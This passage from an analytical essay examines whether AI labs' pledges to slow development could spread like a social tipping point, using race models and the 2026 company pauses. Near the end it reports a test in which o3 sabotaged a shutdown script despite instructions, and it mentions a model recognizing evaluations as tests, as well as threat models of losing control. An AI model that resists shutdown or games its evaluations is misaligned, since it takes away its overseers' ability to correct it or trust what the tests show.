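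Kopp and colleagues add that changes that look sudden often build on decades of smaller events. Someone who credits only the last event may try to repeat it elsewhere without the decades of preparation.

### Power and conflict

Schelling's model of segregation contains only households, which move when they dislike the mix of their neighbours. Krueger and colleagues report that critics fault it for omitting factors such as differences in wealth and the government policies that enforced segregation. Some American authorities used the theory as a reason to discriminate, limiting the number of minority residents in white neighbourhoods to stay below the supposed tipping point. More recent data suggest that between 1970 and 2010 tipping came to depend less on white residents' attitudes and more on whether they could find housing elsewhere.

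A count of early adopters would also have missed a difference in how Britain and the Netherlands developed offshore wind. The industry boomed in Britain in the early 2000s but stagnated in the Netherlands, although the two countries had started from similar positions. Krueger and colleagues report that researchers attribute Britain's success to the Crown Estate, the public body that manages the seabed, which organized the new industry. The Dutch tried to promote wind farms within their existing rules.

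Opponents can also use the theory. In December 2023 Haitham Al Ghais, secretary general of the oil exporters' organization OPEC, warned that pressure on fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", which is what campaigners had been hoping for. If both sides believe in a threshold, those who stand to lose have a strong reason to spend money on resistance before it is reached, so a campaign that announces it is close to the threshold may provoke the opposition that stops it.

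Researchers who promote positive tipping points discuss conflict. Alkemade and colleagues include lobbying, fossil fuel subsidies and misinformation among the balancing feedbacks. But this can make lobbying sound like an automatic response of constant strength. An oil company that loses a vote can sue or fund another candidate, and a feedback diagram doesn't show which it will choose.

### Judging a system in advance

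The best answer to the charge of hindsight is to make a judgement before the outcome is known. Lenton and colleagues published a method for doing this in 2025, and Alkemade and colleagues summarize it in five steps.

1. Define the system, for example the British car market, and the outcome you want.
2. Assess whether it could tip. Has this system, or one like it, tipped before or elsewhere? Could any of its reinforcing feedbacks become strong enough to drive the change?
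3. Measure how far the change has got.
4. Find the people and conditions with the most influence over it.
5. Choose the actions that could trigger the change, and their order.

If the answer at the second step is no, a tipping point is unlikely and the planner should expect some other kind of change. That makes the method more useful than a search for success stories, because a campaign can use it to recognize when to try something else. But the second step relies on comparisons with systems that have supposedly tipped, and researchers may have misjudged those systems. The method also doesn't give a numerical threshold for "strong enough".

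Alkemade and colleagues also propose looking for "early opportunity signals", which are signs that an established technology is becoming easier to displace. The most important signal is slower recovery from shocks. Suppose petrol cars lose some market share in a bad month, and each month the remaining loss is g times what it was the month before, where g is the loop gain from the first section. If g is 0.5, petrol cars recover half the loss after one month, but if g is 0.9, recovering half takes more than six months.

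New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the market share fluctuates more. The variance of these fluctuations is proportional to

1 / (1 − g²)

which is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. At g = 1 the market no longer recovers at all. Growing, longer-lasting fluctuations may therefore show that a tipping point is near before anyone has seen the system tip.

Alkemade and colleagues report such slowing in the market share of petrol and diesel cars in China and Europe from 2020, before that share fell abruptly. Their study was published in 2024, after the fall. The pandemic and stricter European emission limits also began to affect the market in 2020, and either could have kept petrol sales from recovering even if no tipping point was near. In Britain, spikes of interest in online advertisements for used electric cars have been growing and taking longer to fade.

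A more basic limitation is that the signals may not appear at all. Abrams and colleagues explain that a system recovers more slowly when gradual pressure weakens its old state, but it may show no such slowing when a chance shock tips it or when conditions change too fast for it to keep up. They name fast-changing conditions as the typical cause of tipping in societies, so the signals may well be absent where campaigners most want them.

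Abrams and colleagues answer critics of single thresholds with the example of the Amazon rainforest, which might survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth under others. A threshold that moves with conditions is more realistic, but it also makes claims about tipping harder to refute. If a campaign stalls at 30 percent, its supporters can always say that conditions moved the threshold to 40. Such a claim is testable only if someone writes down beforehand where the threshold will be under each set of conditions.

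### Predictions that people made beforehand

The best predictions come from laboratory experiments, where the models of Centola's and Andreoni's teams predicted the results well. But both teams designed their own games and could set the payoffs, which nobody can do for a country.

Krueger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a lake's food web, and warning signals appeared more than a year before the lake finished changing. In another experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the signals crossed preset limits, and a developing bloom of cyanobacteria reversed. The evidence is weaker for lakes that nobody was manipulating. In five such lakes that had clearly shifted, the signals were often present, sometimes years ahead, but different indicators gave conflicting results.

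Predictions about societies are much harder to score. In the 2000s the climate scientist James Hansen told Iowa's utilities regulator that blocking one proposed coal plant might be a social tipping point that led to a change of policy, as Kopp and colleagues recount. The company cancelled the plant in 2009. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about a sixth in 2023, but this doesn't show that Hansen was right, because the main cause was cheap natural gas and a national limit on carbon emissions failed in the Senate in 2010.

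Alkemade and colleagues compare the British car market of 2025 with the Norwegian one of about 2015. Electric cars' share of the Norwegian market nearly doubled over the next three years. Their share of the British market was about 20 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. Since 2024, British law has required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars. As in the taxed town, if sales keep climbing, it will be hard to know whether the market has tipped or manufacturers are just complying with the law.

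### Tests that a campaigner can use

The evidence therefore calls for tests that don't depend on the shape of a curve.

- **Does the change continue when the push stops?** The taxed town fails this test and the imitating town passes it.
- **Does each adopter measurably raise the chance of the next?** This shows whether there is a reinforcing feedback at all.
- **Does the new state survive a setback?** A subsidy may end, a hostile government may take office, or a scandal may discredit the people who led the change.

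None of the three locates the threshold, but a campaigner can often do without knowing exactly where it was.

The second test is easy to get wrong because neighbours often buy the same thing for a shared reason, without influencing one another. If a whole street gets solar panels, the residents may have copied one another, or the same salesman may have persuaded them all. Krueger and colleagues cite Californian data in which one more solar installation raised the probability of another by nearly one percentage point. Even a real effect cannot sustain itself if the loop gain stays below 1.

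Smoking shows why each change needs its own test. Tavoni and Pizziol list giving up smoking among their examples of rather abrupt social tipping. But the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022, an average of less than one percentage point a year. The rules about where people may smoke changed much faster. In March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs.

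The ban is still in force, so the first test can only be indirect. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban and found that their support for smoke-free pubs rose from 13 to 46 percent. More of them also banned smoking at home, where the law didn't apply.

For the second test, the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser used American workplace smoking bans. A ban at a husband's office gives him a reason to stop smoking but doesn't affect his wife directly, so if she also stops, he has probably influenced her. They estimated in 2007 that people whose spouses smoke are 40 percent more likely to smoke.

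The evidence on the third test comes from the Netherlands and is less encouraging. The country banned smoking in bars in 2008 but exempted small bars without staff in 2010, and smoking soon became common in Dutch bars again. Two years had not been long enough for the new norm to survive without the law. The Dutch Supreme Court ended the exemption in 2014. Ireland never relaxed its ban in this way, so nobody knows whether the norm would have lasted there.

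Prohibition in the United States looked even more like a cascade. By 1919, more than half the states had outlawed the sale of alcohol, one after another. The states took only thirteen months to ratify a constitutional amendment that extended the ban to the whole country from January 1920. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write it, said the amendment was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

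Drinking had failed the first test by then. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when the ban began, but rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years, while the ban was still in force. The result of the second test is less clear. A dry state had a reason to want dry neighbours, because smugglers brought in alcohol from wet ones. Among drinkers, the feedback probably ran the other way, because each new customer helped keep an illegal bar in business.

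The setback was the Great Depression, which made the government want the tax revenue from alcohol. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933, three years after Sheppard's remark. Mississippi kept its own ban until 1966.

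## AI developers who wait for each other

In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies said within hours of each other that AI development should slow down, and by late November most of their companies had released new models. One explanation is that each company would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. Another is that each wants the others to slow down while it carries on. Restraint could spread by itself only if the first explanation is right.

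### Two games

Suppose two AI companies each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers show how well one of them does, depending on what its rival chooses. In the game called the prisoner's dilemma, they look like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing, whether its rival races or slows, and the same is true for its rival. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

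In the assurance game, the 3 and the 4 have changed places:

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 1 |

Here a company does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to slow or to race. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so slowing is better when *q* is above one half.

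Only the assurance game can tip, because in that game raising *q* far enough changes what the companies do. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing isn't worthwhile whatever a company believes about its rival, just as nobody adopted the new office program once the private gain *t* was too large. Companies that play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can still restrain each other by threatening to race later, but the threat loses its force if the winner of this race might get so far ahead that there is no later race.

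It is hard to tell from companies' public statements which game they are in. A racing company gains in both games when its rival slows, with its payoff rising from 1 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 1 to 3 in the assurance game. A company in either game could therefore sincerely call on the others to slow down. Once a rival has slowed, a company in the prisoner's dilemma keeps racing, while one in the assurance game slows too.

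### What turns one game into the other

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. In a simplified version of the model, the two rivals are equal, and one who races always beats one who pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each side.

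| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game once C is above about 2.3. If losing the race safely is still worth 0.3 times as much as victory, because the winner shares some of the benefits, the threshold falls to about 1.3. The players act on how bad they *believe* a catastrophe would be, so an accident or a convincing piece of research could change the game without any change in the technology.

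The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model describes governments, and company directors may weigh a catastrophe against profit differently.

In the right-hand column of the table, the harm from a catastrophe is the same in both rows, so it does not affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this point. Holding back from a nuclear first strike makes a country's own survival more likely, but a developer that holds back while its rival races may not reduce the danger at all, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to wait, however terrible the disaster. But Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a state pauses even if its rival races, for instance when it is so far ahead that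 it can expect to win anyway. When the two are nearly level, they find a race unless the expected harm from a catastrophe is high.

An agreement to slow also has to survive the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and makes the reward for breaking it depend on how quickly the other side notices. If losing the race is worth nothing, cheating pays when

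(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) × (value of winning) > 1

Suppose winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the rival notices at once, a cheater has about an even chance of winning, which makes cheating worth 0.9. If the cheater can secretly build a lead that raises the chance of winning to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.44.

### When safe conduct spreads

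*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. If it does, a losing team gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. An enmity of 1 means that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

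Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is larger than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* no higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity cuts it to 40 percent. If the teams know they are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

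Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams behave more dangerously the more they know about each other. The experiments in which a poll helped groups change involved a different kind of information, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Slowing can become safer when a team learns that a rival would like to slow, but it becomes riskier if the team learns that the rival has almost caught up.

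*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whichever rivals are doing best. A developer that skips safety works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses its gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) summarizes the result for a race whose prize is close. Safe work is better for the developers as a group once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation favours it only once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

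If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those limits are 33 and 78 percent. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each, while one that skips safety against a safe rival gets 1.5 × (1 − *p*). A developer with a safe rival therefore does better by staying safe only if *p* is above 67 percent.

| Risk that an unsafe developer loses everything | Result when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast |
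|---|---|
| Below 33% | Developers as a group earn more by skipping safety |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67–78% | Assurance game, but imitation favours unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Assurance game, and imitation favours safe work |

These risks are far higher than most companies would admit to running. The model also includes only the developers' own losses, so a 10 percent risk of a disaster that killed millions of bystanders would fall in the top row, where, according to the 2020 paper, regulation is unnecessary.

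The benefits of speed also arrive much sooner than the dangers. In a race game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from earlier work, a company earns 1.4 more points in every round by being unsafe, whether or not its rival is safe, and the risk of a setback counts only at the end. A board that looks one quarter ahead may therefore see a prisoner's dilemma in what looks like an assurance game over ten years.

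### Promises that depend on other promises

Now assume the companies are in an assurance game. Five of them have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, meaning the number of others that must slow down before they will. The company with threshold 0 slows on its own, the company with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all five have slowed, as in Granovetter's crowd. If the second company's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first company slows and nobody follows.

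Those same five companies could still all slow down if they exchanged conditional commitments. Each would sign a contract to slow down on a set day, provided enough others had signed by then. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, all five can sign, because each would have four others slowing with it. Since they would all start on the same day, none would have to go first at a loss. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect only after countries with two thirds of the market had ratified it.

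The contract has to define slowing so precisely that everyone can tell whether a signatory has done it. It also has to be legal, and American competition regulators are suspicious of rivals who make their plans depend on each other's. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to offer its only rival a truce on prices. An agreement to make AI safer is easier to justify than one to raise coupon prices, but a company's lawyers will still hesitate. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. OpenAI needs no antitrust exemption for safety measures it takes alone, and its head, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for one before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

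### What the companies have said and done

A company loses little by saying that AI should slow down or by promising to slow down under some condition, but it loses a lot if it gives something up without waiting for anyone else.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asks developers to pause for six months | Words |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Promise withdrawn |
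| August 2026 | OpenAI holds back its biggest training run | Costly act |
| 12 September | Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | Words |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators | Unconditional promise |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Costly act |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise |
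| 30 November | Amodei outlines a law that would slow every frontier developer | Conditional on Congress |
| 30 November | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Words |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay and a 14-day waiting rule | Costly acts, on its own word |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories agree on dates | Voluntary promise |

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company four months later. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

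Anthropic's threshold has changed several times. Its safety policy used to include a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did, which is a threshold of zero. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, describes a later pledge as applying only if every rival did the same, which is a threshold of four among five companies. The delay announced in November was again unconditional, but only for a matter of weeks.

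OpenAI has set a condition that could weaken restraint instead. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest costly acts on the list. In August it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test its new model, Astra, which was extremely good at hacking. The outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognized about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it in September anyway. After another incident that month, OpenAI paused again. It has since said it made that decision without knowing what standards its rivals applied, which a company in an assurance game needs to know.

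### Nine hours in September

The events of 12 September looked most like a cascade. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and at 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct.

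Their actual commitments were much less impressive. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis said the details still needed work. Altman went furthest by promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, but he said this in an interview the day before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have been the reason.

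That Saturday night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the companies only wanted rules that suited them. The challenge was fair, and Anthropic has partly met it. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have started work there.

The White House accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, so it has wider support than any other step, but it requires the least and does not limit how fast anyone trains a model. Channel NewsAsia (2026) reports that the companies and the White House agreed to the terms on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep models from getting into systems they shouldn't. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will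 aim" to have had an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

### Six weeks

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay gave up half of its lead.

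Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, which supports the claim that training really was delayed. The filing also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month before the delay became an example for others.

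Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would spend the pause refining those models, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build more capable ones has a similar weakness, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

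### What carried on

AI companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz's end-of-November round-up lists OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon. These releases don't break any promise, because Amodei said from the start that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". But nobody has stated how many models a year would be too many, so nobody can tell whether the companies are keeping to the slower pace they called for.

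OpenAI has proposed perplexity in pretraining as a common measure. It published figures for its own models and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. A limit on how fast perplexity may fall would limit progress in pretraining. However, the number depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into pieces, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. It also doesn't reflect later stages of training, which make a model much more capable. And if the figures were comparable, each company could see how close its rivals were, and that information makes the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe more dangerous.

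The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison with Cold War missile treaties. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but so far only at companies that let them in.

Meta signed the accord but has not joined the calls to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company in this position may hold back a product it considers dangerous and still treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

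Chinese developers are even less likely to wait. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Amodei accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would cover about four delays like Anthropic's.

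Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls on chips. This raises Δ in the formula Δ/*e*, which gives the leader more room for safety, but it may also raise *e*, the enmity, and cancel the gain. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The New Indian Express argues that this emphasis is wrong, since a country that is behind will stop racing only when it fears a catastrophe more.

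Investors give developers another reason to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He doubts that such a company should set the pace. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures might let competitors pull ahead. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on 30 November, the day it announced its delay, but a major index added the shares the same day, which forces some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors would accept a six-week delay, and no evidence that they would accept a six-month one.

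### Is this a cascade?

The results on the three tests from the previous section are mixed. The first test is whether restraint continues after the pressure behind it stops. That pressure came from the summer's accidents, the employees' letter and an election campaign. Restraint did persist to some extent: by December the election was over and the Hugging Face attack was almost five months old, yet Anthropic was still holding back its training run and the signatories of the accord had just agreed on dates. But OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own problems and ended when it judged them under control. A better test would be whether a company slows down in a month without new pressure.

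The second test is whether one company's step makes the next company's more likely. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators clearly had this effect, since Altman referred to it and matched it within three hours. No step that required a sacrifice has visibly done the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each attributed their delays to their own security and safety needs, and neither said it was following the other.

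Anthropic's example may also discourage restraint. Amodei says that the company's good practices spread more easily while it leads the field, and admits that its lead speeds the field up. thezvi concludes that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic induces others to race too. If it slows down enough to lose the lead, its example will influence other developers less.

The record on the third test, surviving a setback, is poor. Anthropic's old promise to pause alone did not survive competition. The plan for embedded evaluators survived President Trump's reaction to the September essay, when he dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", but his opposition did the companies no harm. The setback that matters would be a rival overtaking a company that had slowed. 80,000 Hours argues that this gets more likely as AI takes over AI research. A company that pauses for a month now falls about a month behind,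 but it could fall several months behind once a rival's models do the research around the clock.

### A coalition that came apart

Banks have tried something similar on climate. In April 2021, 43 of them founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Membership eventually grew to more than 140 banks. If a bank's competitors had made the same promise, it did not have to fear being the only one to turn away an oil company's business.

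Banks gave up little by joining. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that members had not cut lending to the polluting industries covered by their targets any more than other banks had. Meanwhile, Republican officials in the United States had begun to investigate members, and some accused the climate alliances of acting as a cartel.

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules, but HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. The alliance closed in October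 2025.

Restraint among the five AI companies with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 could collapse in the same way. If all five have slowed and one of those with threshold 2 drops out, the company that needs four others starts racing again. The company that needs three others then has only two, so it starts racing too, and the remaining company that needs two follows for the same reason. Only the company with threshold 0, which would have slowed anyway, is still slowed.

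A coalition can protect itself by penalizing members who leave, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade ban, or by recruiting members who would stay even if some others left. The White House accord has so far done neither. A company that left would lose some goodwill in Washington but no customers.

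## Whether restraint could spread before reliance on AI is hard to undo

AI developers and governments may not get a second attempt at restraint. If people rely on AI more each year, restraint that requires giving up little today could later require giving up more than anyone will accept. By contrast, the banks that left their climate alliance could found another in ten years, and it wouldn't be much harder than it was in 2021.

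### What could make the present course hard to leave

The best evidence so far concerns skills. In one trial, high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than other students once they had to work without it. In Poland, 19 experienced doctors got used to an AI assistant that points out precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found such growths in about a fifth fewer patients than before they started using it. The Polish study had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline.

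Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model to see where such losses might lead. H is a population's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that it hands over to AI. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half is learning, which requires practice and so shrinks as people delegate more. It also builds on existing skill, so it is very slow when H is close to zero. The second half is forgetting. People delegate more the further the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, where a K of 1 is the level of a human expert. This creates a reinforcing feedback, because people who delegate more practise less and get worse, which gives them more reason to delegate.

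| AI's ability (K) | Skill that people keep in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The drop is steepest at a K of about 0.85, though this threshold ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. Park and colleagues estimate K from tests such as the American bar exam and a set of programming problems, and they put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. If they are right, AI passed the 0.85 threshold more than three years ago, though they acknowledge that test results may overstate what a model can do at work.

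Park and colleagues also conclude that a society that had delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to get it back, but their formula leaves out teachers. With the learning rate that best fits their data, 0.013 a year, people who start from zero and never use AI again need about 350 years to get halfway to full skill. Yet six-year-olds start from roughly zero in arithmetic and learn most of it within ten years, because adults teach them. The formula may describe a skill that no living person still has, but not one that most people have neglected and a few still practise. When Park and colleagues gave people more to build on, recovery took about a third as long, and they recommend keeping up training programmes and apprenticeships.

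The data behind the model are thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate from one result each for students, doctors, satellite navigation users and airline pilots, and a model with an adjustable rate can always match a single result. They also fitted the model to 102 average scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022. The fit was close (R² = 0.946), but much of the closeness probably reflects lasting differences between countries. In this fit, D stood for internet use because ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. The data include no collapse or recovery, and Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis".

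In the simulations, when K is 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI nearly doubles the skill they keep, from 0.16 to 0.31, but the loss is still heavy. Similarly, American aviation regulators already advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

An economy can depend on AI financially before AI does much of the economy's work. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he added that other activity would have filled part of the gap without the AI boom. In November 2025, California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned that enthusiasm for AI stocks was raising the state's income-tax revenue and might not last. A legislator who votes to slow AI therefore risks a budget shortfall the next year, while the benefit may be that an accident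 doesn't happen. The fall in share prices after the 2026 elections was a small example of the cost of slowing AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues take this reasoning much further. Governments serve citizens partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If AI did the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect everyone else and lose little. People might then lose their influence step by step, without any AI system seizing power. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the outcome. The nearest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less democratic, though political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause.

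Researchers in Oxford and Berlin have proposed the term "Silicon Boundary" for the point at which AI does a society more harm than good. The announcement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), lists nine areas where AI has such effects, including mental health and financial markets, but gives no measured threshold for any of them. The definition also conflates AI doing more harm than good with a society being unable to stop using it, although either can happen without the other. The more useful part of the concept is that the boundaries can move, and stronger institutions push them further away.

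Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's contain reinforcing feedbacks but no balancing ones, such as the tendency of people who lose their jobs or freedoms to organize. He expects that AI could divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth and people who have lost by it. He also thinks that the expectation of superhuman AI might change politics enough to redirect the technology before any such system exists, which he calls a "social singularity". His critique makes a steady loss of human power less believable, but it doesn't make restraint more likely, because he accepts that a government may suppress a movement against AI and so preserve the status quo for decades.

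People could undo all these kinds of reliance if they accepted some losses, but not reliance on an AI system that prevented them from switching it off or retraining it. So far the evidence for that danger comes mostly from tests. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. If that happened, people could no longer restrain AI, however many of them wanted to.

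### A threshold that moves

The formula for the switching point, p* = (a + t) / (a + b), can be applied when reliance on AI and support for restraint are both growing. In an invented example, a hundred equally important governments each decide whether to limit AI development. Each government gains 1 from having the same policy as the others, whichever policy it is (a = b = 1). A government that sets no limit also gets a private gain, t, in taxes and jobs. This gain starts at 0.2 and doubles every year as the economy comes to rely on AI. At the start, 40 governments have accepted limits, and campaigners win over more each year.

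| Time | Share needed before the rest gain by joining | Support growing by 30 points a year | Support growing by 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 year | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 years | 90% | Threshold already passed | 80% |
| 2.3 years | 100% | Threshold already passed | 86% |

The faster campaign meets the threshold after one year, and from then on the remaining governments gain by joining. The slower campaign doubles its support in two years but never gets closer than about 8 points to the threshold. After 2.3 years the private gain reaches 1, and no government has a reason to join even if the other 99 have joined. To reach the threshold, a campaign has to add about 25 points of support a year.

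The slower campaign could still succeed if reliance grew more slowly. If the private gain doubled every two years instead of every year, support growing by 20 points a year would reach the threshold after about 15 months. A rule requiring hospitals to keep enough staff who can work without AI would slow the growth of t. It would not restrain any developer, but it would leave more time for rules that do.

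Nobody has measured t for a real government or knows how fast it grows. It might level off, or fall sharply after an accident. In the example, campaigners also succeed at a fixed rate, but real governments probably get harder to persuade as their revenue from AI grows.

### A climate model in which speed decides

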